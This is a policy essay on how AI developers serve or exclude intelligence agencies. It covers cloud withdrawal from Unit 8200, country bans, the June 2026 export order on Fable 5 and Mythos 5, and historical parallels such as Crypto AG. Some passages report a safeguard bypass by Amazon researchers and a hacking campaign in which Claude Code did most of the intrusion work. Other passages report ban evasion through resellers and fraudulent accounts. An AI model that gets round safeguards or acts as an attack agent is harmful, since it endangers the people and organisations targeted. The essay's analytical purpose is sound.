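The effects inside Microsoft were larger than the September announcement suggested. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (Globes, May 2026) reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after an internal investigation into the ministry's use of Azure, and that several managers in the branch's governance department had already left. Headquarters suspected that the Israeli office had not been open about what military units were doing, and temporarily put it under Microsoft France. *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (Globes, August 2026) reported that a former head of Nvidia Israel would take over.

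In its final report, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, to review them regularly afterwards, and to let staff report concerns anonymously. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) describes the same measures. Microsoft also promises to re-examine how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This promise is probably more important for AI developers, because an employee with an allied government's clearance may know about a forbidden use and be unable to tell a manager at headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises the report for omitting the staff departures and points out that nobody examined the data.

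Outside pressure has had mixed results. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that Microsoft's processing of the calls had facilitated war crimes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well its human rights checks work, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review*.

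Unit 8200 probably lost less than Microsoft's critics hoped. Microsoft's report cites press accounts that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Globes reported that by May, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, whose contracts with Israel are thought to make it hard for them to withdraw. The ministry and Microsoft both wanted to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

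Amazon was already doing comparable work. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition of Palestinians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* dates the upload to early 2024, well before Microsoft withdrew any services. The army therefore had a second supplier, though moving that much data still takes time and money.

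The withdrawal may also have unintentionally hampered an American prosecution. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, recorded 50 phone conversations of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi and gave six of the recordings to the FBI. American prosecutors accuse al-Muhtadi of joining the October 2023 attack. According to a Shin Bet document, Israel has been unable to open the original recordings since Microsoft blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop prosecutors from authenticating the copies, and the court had not ruled by mid-October.

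If the small news site's account is right, recordings on a disabled service had gone to an agency that Microsoft's announcement did not mention, and then to the American police. A supplier that may need to cut off an agency should agree in advance on how the agency can retrieve evidence without continuing the surveillance.

### Who gets access now

Meta has done more than any other developer to treat allies as a group. When it opened its Llama models to American national security agencies in November 2024, it said it would make similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and EU institutions.

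Once an agency has downloaded Llama, Meta cannot take the model back if the government changes or the agency abuses it. Meta's decision to make an exception for a country is therefore close to permanent, and seems to call for more scrutiny than a cloud contract. An exception for a whole government also treats a spy agency the same as a military hospital.

Britain's access to Anthropic's Mythos, through the AI Security Institute, is narrower and harder to judge. The institute, which tests advanced AI, belongs to Britain's science and technology department but works with its security agencies, including the part of GCHQ that defends networks. It is not publicly known whether GCHQ can give Mythos its own tasks or only receives test results. Testing could warn Britain about flaws in its own systems. If GCHQ can also use Mythos to look for flaws in foreign systems, the institute is giving it access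 to a tool for spying.

Other European agencies use a mix of American and local suppliers. The Financial Times reported that GCHQ and Britain's two other main intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 to keep classified material in an Amazon cloud. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has used software from the American company Palantir since 2016 and renewed the contract for three years in December 2025, although France has long tried to develop a replacement.

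The French armed forces ministry has a framework agreement to run language models from Mistral, a Paris company, on French infrastructure. France's foreign intelligence service is part of that ministry, but the agreement alone does not show that the service uses the models. Because Mistral is French, the NSA is an allied agency for it, while French agencies belong to its own government.

### Depending on an American supplier

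Allied governments have reason to want their own models, because American authorities can use the CLOUD Act of 2018 to compel American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement.

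Allies also worry that Washington could cut off their access to American technology. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but several European governments took the episode as a warning. In June 2026, an American export order led to the suspension of Anthropic's best models. An ally that had built its analysis around one of them would have had no say in that order.

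Israel's justice ministry saw the same danger in Europe, warning in 2022 that French and German laws on corporate human rights checks could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, +972 Magazine reports. For the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 had stored, Israel's dependence on foreign cloud services was one of the few means of stopping the surveillance.

An ally that runs an open model locally has control over it, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. A developer could offer a fair compromise by publishing its grounds for suspending service and giving notice except in emergencies, though it cannot promise that its own government will do the same.

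### The example of commercial spyware

Companies have sold spying tools to friendly governments before. NSO Group, an Israeli company that WhatsApp sued, makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages or switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments, to fight terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry licenses its exports.

These conditions did not prevent abuse. In 2021, news organisations working with Amnesty International reported that customers had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians in several countries. Some customers were NATO democracies. Poland's justice minister said in 2024 that Polish agencies had targeted 578 people with Pegasus between 2017 and 2022, and an opposition senator who ran an election campaign was among those hacked. Spain's intelligence chief lost her job in 2022 after acknowledging that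 her agency had spied on Catalan separatists with a judge's approval. Pegasus was also found on the phones of American diplomats working on Uganda.

The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, which restricts its access to American technology. President Biden's order of March 2023 barred American agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Agencies had to consider whether other customers had used the product against dissidents or journalists, and whether the seller had cut those customers off. A company could therefore lose American business because of how customers elsewhere used its product.

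Later American policy has been less strict. In August 2025 the immigration agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel, and that autumn American investors bought control of NSO.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments to agree on rules for the whole market in hacking tools. More than 20 governments have endorsed its voluntary code of practice, under which states should control exports, limit their own agencies' use of the tools, and provide independent oversight and remedies for victims. Italy and Greece endorsed the code after spyware scandals of their own, so a government's endorsement doesn't show that its agencies follow the code.

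The spyware company Paragon said it sold only to the United States and allied democracies. In January 2025, WhatsApp told about 90 users that Paragon's spyware had targeted them, including an Italian journalist and people who rescue migrants at sea. Paragon ended its Italian contracts, saying the government had refused its offer to help investigate whether the tool had been used on the journalist. An Italian parliamentary committee found that the country's agencies had lawfully targeted some activists, but it found no evidence that they had targeted the journalist. Seven months after Paragon withdrew, Meta added Italy to the countries whose agencies could use Llama.

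Most differences between language models and spyware make abuse of the models harder to find. Pegasus leaves traces on a phone that researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab have learned to recognise, but a model that reads intercepted messages leaves none. Outsiders learned of Unit 8200's store only because people inside Microsoft and the unit talked.

### A list of states or a test of each agency?

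An approved list of states is predictable, and a small developer can apply it in an afternoon. A salesperson hoping for a large contract cannot easily argue with it. The company also avoids having to grade foreign governments publicly.

Lists of approved countries are slow to change after abuse and tend to follow diplomatic interests. After the revelations about Pegasus spyware, Israel cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37, the newspaper Calcalist reported. The new list dropped Saudi Arabia and Mexico but included Spain, whose use of Pegasus on Catalan politicians became public five months later.

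A developer could instead ask about the particular agency and the work it wants done. Who approves an operation, and can anyone independent of the agency examine it? Does the oversight cover foreigners and people under occupation, or only citizens? Which partners will receive the results, and what did the agency do the last time someone exposed an abuse?

GCHQ would do fairly well on authorisation because judges review its most intrusive warrants, but the developer would still have to consider the agency's very close ties with the NSA. Unit 8200 would fail if it wanted help with its work on Palestinians' calls, but it might pass if it wanted to protect Israeli hospitals from hackers and the developer could keep the two kinds of work apart. An Italian agency might get help with translation only after agreeing to let an independent body check its use of the tool, which is roughly what Paragon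 says it could not get.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, takes a similar approach to companies. It compares how Microsoft, Anthropic and Palantir responded to warning signs, using the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights as its standard. Under these principles, companies should look for harms connected with their products and take extra care in conflicts.

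A developer cannot inspect a foreign spy agency, but it can read court judgments, oversight reports and journalism, and treat an agency's refusal to answer basic questions as a reason to supply less. Governments already have to make such judgments about one another. A 2019 Canadian law requires the government to issue directions forbidding its agencies to share information when doing so would create a substantial risk of someone being mistreated, and it makes no exception for allies.

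A list is still useful for excluding states that a developer may not legally serve or that have no independent oversight. For other states, the agency test is better, and it is most valuable when the developer cannot take the product back. It would be hard to defend applying the test to Italian or Israeli agencies but not to the NSA.

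## How are rival states' agencies kept out?

American developers refuse to serve rival countries as a whole instead of assessing their agencies one at a time. This excludes ordinary people in China as well as the Ministry of State Security. Most of this restriction is voluntary. American law forbids some help to foreign intelligence services, but its export controls work much better for goods and files that cross a border than for a model that stays on an American server.

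### What developers choose

Each developer publishes a list of countries where it offers its service. Anyone who signs up from an unlisted country breaks the developer's terms, and the company can block internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards from that country. By September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either.

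A ban based on location is easy to avoid, since a Chinese company can open a subsidiary in Singapore and subscribe from there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extends the company's ban to organisations controlled from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. If a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore software firm, the firm can no longer use Claude. If it owns 30%, the firm falls below the threshold, but Anthropic could still decide that the ownership structure gives the Shanghai company control.

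Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The ban therefore applies to many businesses that have never worked for a spy agency. An executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

Anthropic presented the change as a restriction on authoritarian regions, but its list follows American rivalries more closely than systems of government. In 2025 the company offered Claude in the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy whose agencies have used commercial spyware against dissidents.

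### What American law requires

Since 2021, American companies have needed a licence to export any item covered by the Commerce Department's export regulations if they know that it is for a military intelligence agency in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The department normally refuses to grant one. The rule covers the intelligence arms of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. It does not cover China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian body and probably the agency that American developers worry about most. In July 2024 the department proposed a similar rule for civilian intelligence services. It can also add an organisation to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology.

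Another rule bars a "U.S. person" from knowingly supporting a military intelligence agency in those countries without a licence, even if the support involves no American goods or technology. Export law defines "U.S. person" more broadly than surveillance law does, and includes American companies and anyone in the United States. An American engineer who flew to Moscow to adapt a Russian model for the GRU would need a licence.

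The government has punished Americans for this kind of work under a related set of rules on military technology. In 2021 three former members of the US intelligence community and military agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution for providing hacking services to the United Arab Emirates without a licence. The Emirates is an American partner, so the rules cover work for friendly states as well as rivals.

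The restriction on helping fits AI services better than the restriction on exporting, because running a model for a customer is clearly help. But the restriction on helping depends on what the developer knows or has strong reason to suspect, and a foreign agency is unlikely to open an account in its own name.

The government also briefly planned to control the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The rule exempted models with published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open development uncontrolled. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced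 that it would rescind the rule. It promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the Commerce Department was not enforcing the control on weights as of June 2026.

Even an enforced export control on weights would do little to stop people abroad from using a model over the internet. Someone in Beijing can send Claude a question and receive an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change this (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

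### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past one of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws.

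The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. He said the bypass had produced a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

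On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

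Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone that night. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, points out that many people use a model without logging in to it, because their employer's software sends it requests automatically. An American company with a Canadian programmer could have broken the order without anyone noticing.

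Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He cited the rule on military intelligence agencies, which covers only the listed countries, but his order applied to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also didn't explain what such an agency could do with the models. An administration official told Axios instead that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. This suggests that officials were worried about hackers in general and used the military intelligence rule because it was available. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* likewise argues that the order covered all foreigners because export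 control was the only legal tool available.

The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence, usually to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. An export control expert told Reuters that it was also the first time the department had used its power under a 2018 law to impose controls on emerging technologies.

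Whether the order was lawful depends on whether using a model counts as an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. The department could answer that foreign companies copy models by distillation, which means training another model on the original's replies to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code.

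Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is at least plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build a hacking tool might itself be an export. That theory would support blocking dangerous answers, but it gives much less support to an order that also stopped foreigners from asking for help with a spreadsheet. A legal software company sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

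### How the order reached the NSA

The NSA hires only American citizens, so Lutnick's order did not bar its staff from using Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the agency still told some analysts on 19 June, a week after the letter, that their access would end.

The NSA seems to have lost access to Mythos because of how it got the model. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, were using Mythos under Project Glasswing. They therefore depended on a service that Anthropic ran for outside partners, and lost it when Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. A person familiar with the matter told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under separate arrangements. It is unclear why Anthropic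 could not make an exception for a customer whose employees' citizenship is easy to confirm.

The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic partly because it feared that the company might disable a model during an operation. In June, one part of the government unintentionally interrupted another's work. A copy installed on the NSA's own classified network would probably have kept running. Agencies now have another reason to insist on installed copies, which developers can hardly monitor.

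Some of the people best placed to fix Fable were affected too. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could deny access to researchers needed to repair the model.

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Reddie reports that the list included major American companies and government agencies.

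The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique found by Amazon more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to new models and to tell officials quickly about serious misuse. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for some foreign partners, so the measure lasted longest for allies, although Lutnick had justified it by the threat from China and Russia.

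The episode probably denied rival agencies very little. Anthropic already barred users in China and Russia, and an agency willing to lie about its location would also have lied about its users' nationality. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could find the same flaws as Fable. Meanwhile, network defenders lost a useful tool for almost three weeks, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to restore it.

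### The position since July

The rules on military intelligence agencies and on help from U.S. persons still apply, but no comparable public rule governs who may use a hosted model. The government and the companies settle access case by case. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and had to wait until July for approval to release it widely. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

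Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, writes that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Until the second question is answered, American developers cannot promise GCHQ their next models.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's ban did not stop a Chinese group from spying with Claude. In November 2025, the company reported that it had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, which writes and runs programs, to attack about 30 targets, and they got into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

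Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took by likely value. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

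Over about ten days, Anthropic traced the accounts, banned them, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. It later improved its classifiers to recognise similar patterns. Such detection relies on signs visible only across many requests, such as a group of accounts working at inhuman speed on the networks of unrelated organisations.

Several security researchers doubted parts of the account. Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders would need to check the account or search their own networks. It also gave little evidence for blaming the Chinese state, and China denied involvement. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, questioned whether attackers could be getting so much more out of these models than other users.

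Tentler's doubt is less convincing now than in 2025, because by June 2026 Anthropic was describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The lack of evidence about who was responsible is a more lasting problem. A developer that wants the public to believe a particular state used its product in an attack could let an independent investigator examine the records.

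The campaign shows that a regional ban can be of some use even when it fails to keep an agency out. The hackers used a model on Anthropic's servers, so the company could see their work, stop it and warn the victims. Anthropic could not have seen that work if they had run a model on their own computers.

### What other developers have caught

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some users had asked ChatGPT to help design systems for monitoring social media. One asked for a proposal for a tool that would use travel bookings and police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom China has detained in large numbers. That tool is for domestic surveillance rather than foreign espionage, so the case supports the earlier worry that a model that helps a rival's agency spy abroad will also help it monitor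 people at home.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later came back for help editing a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

Google reported in the same month that hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used its Gemini models to research targets, write convincing phishing messages and debug code. It disabled their accounts. Google had not seen any of these groups gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat, but its report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

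These reports cover only the users the companies caught, and some kinds of work are much easier to catch than others. An attempt to break into 30 networks stands out, but an analyst in Moscow who pastes in a German newspaper article and asks for a summary looks like a student. Much intelligence work consists of such reading, so the reports probably miss most of what rival agencies do with American models.

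### Resellers and copies

Other companies can also sell access that a developer refuses to sell. When OpenAI began blocking users in China from its programming interface in July 2024, Microsoft said that access there to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud was unchanged. Unauthorised resellers are harder to control. They open accounts in permitted countries and pass on their customers' requests, so the developer sees the reseller's details instead of the customer's.

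In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to put more than 16 million exchanges through Claude and train their own models on the results. It said one network of resellers had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. If companies can buy access on this scale, so can China's Ministry of State Security. Training on Claude's outputs also makes later bans less effective, because an agency can use the copied skills in a Chinese model without a Claude account.

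A developer that publishes a model's weights has even less control. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to gather and process intelligence. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but it could not take the model back. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work on such models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

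Some American officials have proposed restrictions on Chinese open models in response to distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad limits on open models, Lawfare reports. Restrictions on Chinese models would mostly affect people outside China who want to use them, and Chinese agencies would still have access.

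### China's own developers and its intelligence law

A Chinese agency does not need an American model for most of its work. Chinese models are now at or near the frontier, according to Lawfare, and open ones account for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many developers' models. Their share was below 2% in late 2024. Popularity with programmers is only indirect evidence of how useful a model is to a spy, but these models are good at translating, summarising and searching files.

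American developers can still keep their best models from a rival state's agency for a time. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on the flaws in Amazon's report, but Anthropic says those flaws required none of Mythos 5's special abilities. If Chinese developers need six months to catch up, exclusion gives defenders that long to fix the flaws the new model can find. The delay is valuable in hacking, where a single undiscovered flaw can open thousands of networks. It matters much less in translation, where last year's model is nearly as good as this year's.

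Chinese developers are in a very different position from American ones when their government asks for help. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the agencies request such help. People who obstruct intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and would probably continue to.

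Lawyers disagree about how much the law can demand. The telecommunications company Huawei obtained a legal opinion that it could not be forced to plant secret access in its equipment, and Article 8 of the law requires intelligence work to respect people's rights. But this should give foreign customers little reassurance, because the ruling party can pressure a company without citing any statute, and the company has no independent court where it can challenge that pressure.

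American law also compels companies to help spies. Section 702 orders, for example, make American providers hand over foreigners' messages. A German company could reasonably say about American suppliers much of what Anthropic says about Chinese ones. The difference is that an American company can challenge the orders in court. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with orders under section 702's predecessor and took its case to the surveillance court. The government proposed fining it $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost, and the proceedings stayed largely secret until 2014, but judges outside the intelligence agencies heard its objections and could have ruled in its favour.

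## Could help from AI developers weaken the restraints on spying?

Yahoo's dispute reached a judge, but few espionage disputes do, and international law forbids little spying outright. Much of the restraint on spying has therefore come from practical limits. Agencies have had too few analysts and linguists to read everything they collect, and they have feared exposure. They have also avoided some operations because rivals could retaliate in kind, or because of unwritten rules about acceptable targets and methods.

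AI is already easing one restraint on spying, the shortage of people to read what agencies collect. Its effect on the other restraints is much less certain, and most of the useful evidence comes from cases that did not involve language models.

### What it costs to read a million messages

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which captures what they say. He points out that computers made surveillance cheap long ago, but somebody still had to listen to conversations and make sense of them. He argues that this need for human labour has always limited mass spying, and that AI is about to remove the limit.

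A rough calculation shows how large the change could be. Suppose an agency has intercepted a million messages in a foreign language, each about 200 words long. Agencies don't publish their costs, so all these figures are assumptions:

- A linguist reads a message in two minutes, works 1,800 hours a year and costs the agency $150,000 a year, including an office and a security clearance.
- A model reads 600 tokens (fragments of words) for each message, including its instructions, and writes a summary of 100 tokens. It costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.
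- A linguist spends six minutes checking each message that the model marks as important.

| Method | Model | Linguists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguists read everything | $0 | $2.78 million | $2.78 million |
| Model reads everything, linguists check 10% | $3,300 | $833,000 | $837,000 |
| Model reads everything, linguists check 1% | $3,300 | $83,000 | $87,000 |
| Model reads everything, nobody checks | $3,300 | $0 | $3,300 |

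Without the model, linguists would need more than 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of one person's time. Using the model and checking 1% of its work makes the job about 32 times cheaper. If the model cost ten times as much, perhaps because it needed special hardware on a classified network, the job would still be about 24 times cheaper.

The result depends far more on how much people check than on the price of the model. An agency can save more money only by cutting the checks, which are meant to catch the model's mistakes. Schneier accepts that AI tools miss important things and get others wrong, but adds that people do too.

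When AI can read messages cheaply, agencies can also ask different kinds of questions. Schneier's examples include finding everyone who is spreading a rumour or planning to attend a protest, and identifying a person's confidants by looking at whom they tell secrets to. No agency would have spent 18 years of a linguist's time on such questions, but at a third of a cent per message it hardly needs a reason to ask them.

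History suggests that agencies will read more ordinary people's messages if AI makes it easier. Agencies have widened their surveillance after earlier technical changes that didn't require a language model. The NSA began searching Americans' telegrams once they arrived on magnetic tape, and Unit 8200 began storing millions of Palestinians' calls once it had space in Microsoft's cloud.

Schneier also expects people who know they are constantly being watched to conform and censor themselves. This effect is less certain for foreign espionage, because its targets seldom know about it.

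### Crypto AG and the fear of exposure

When a model replaces an agency's linguists, it also removes people who might object or talk to a journalist. Past objectors include Edward Snowden, a contractor, and the 43 Israeli reservists who refused to spy on Palestinians. A developer's engineers could become witnesses in place of the linguists, but only if they can see what the agency is doing.

The Swiss company Crypto AG shows how long a supplier can keep such a secret. It sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and from 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly owned it. The agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation, and the Daily Herald carried the Post's account as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. At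 times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines.

Crypto AG's help to intelligence agencies grew gradually. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. By 1960 the CIA was paying him a retainer of $70,000 a year. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed, and in 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND bought the company. American AI developers have also limited sales at their government's request, much as Hagelin did at first. There is no public evidence that any of them has weakened a product so that spies can read its customers' secrets.

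Crypto's engineers constantly endangered the operation. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed the flaws in Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The NSA considered another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm so strong that the company had to keep it from foreign governments. The agencies eventually recruited a Swedish mathematician whose reputation discouraged colleagues from asking questions. If AI did most of the design work at such a company, its owners would have fewer people to deceive. This is conjecture, but a hidden flaw in a language model would also be harder to find than the ones Caflisch tested for.

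Suspicion alone did surprisingly little damage to Crypto's sales. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts in the publicity that followed, but Iran itself began buying again almost immediately.

Few governments protested even after firm proof came in February 2020. Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* suggests that a government would have admitted its own negligence by complaining. Swiss prosecutors dropped their case. Swissinfo also reports that Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993 and later worked with the Americans to gather information abroad.

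The company that suffered the heaviest commercial penalty had bought Crypto's brand in 2018, and its chairman said he had known nothing about the operation. The Swiss government held up the company's applications for export licences, according to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3515/2020, B-4393/2020* (2020). Swissinfo's *Encryption firm Crypto International to cut most of its Swiss staff* reports that the company then planned to cut 83 of its 85 Swiss jobs. Exposure therefore came too late to restrain the people who ran the operation, and it mainly hurt others.

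### What the Snowden disclosures cost American companies

In 2013 Snowden revealed PRISM, under which the NSA obtained foreigners' data from American internet companies. Many people expected foreign customers to leave those companies. *The Economic Cost of PRISM on the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry* (2013), from the Washington think tank ITIF, forecast that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion.

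The research firm Forrester soon published a much larger number, up to $180 billion by 2016, in *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*. It reached this number by adding foreign providers, web hosting and outsourcing, though later articles often present it as a forecast for American cloud companies. Forrester analyst James Staten told TahawulTech that the numbers were "purposely inflated" to show what would follow if ITIF was right.

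Later estimates were far lower. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* put the loss to American cloud and outsourcing companies at $47 billion over three years. *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad* (Henderson, 2015) reports a loss of just over $500 million between 2014 and 2016 for cloud services and platforms alone. That is about one-fortieth of ITIF's lowest forecast. These figures come from a mid-2014 survey of more than 3,000 businesses, so they are partly forecasts too. ITIF disagreed, saying in 2015 that losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion (Fortune, 2015), but it gave no new total.

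In Forrester's survey, 26% of foreign businesses had reduced or stopped spending on American internet services. About a third of those gave surveillance as a reason, which would be roughly 9% of all foreign businesses surveyed. More than half of those surveyed did not trust American outsourcers with sensitive information, but most seem to have encrypted their data and stayed with American providers.

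Governments and buyers in state-influenced markets reacted more strongly against American companies. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* lists examples from a New America Foundation study. Germany said it would end a contract with Verizon, Brazil chose Saab's fighter jets over Boeing's, and Cisco and other companies reported falling sales in China. Price and industrial policy may also explain some of these losses.

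AI developers could lose more trust than cloud companies did. A customer can encrypt files before storing them with an American company, but normally has to send text to a hosted model in readable form. A worried foreign customer can instead download a model, and many of the most popular downloadable models are Chinese. The US government has also shown that it can cut foreigners off from an American model overnight. There is no good measure yet of how many foreign customers have left an AI developer because it works with spies.

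### The 2015 understanding between China and the United States

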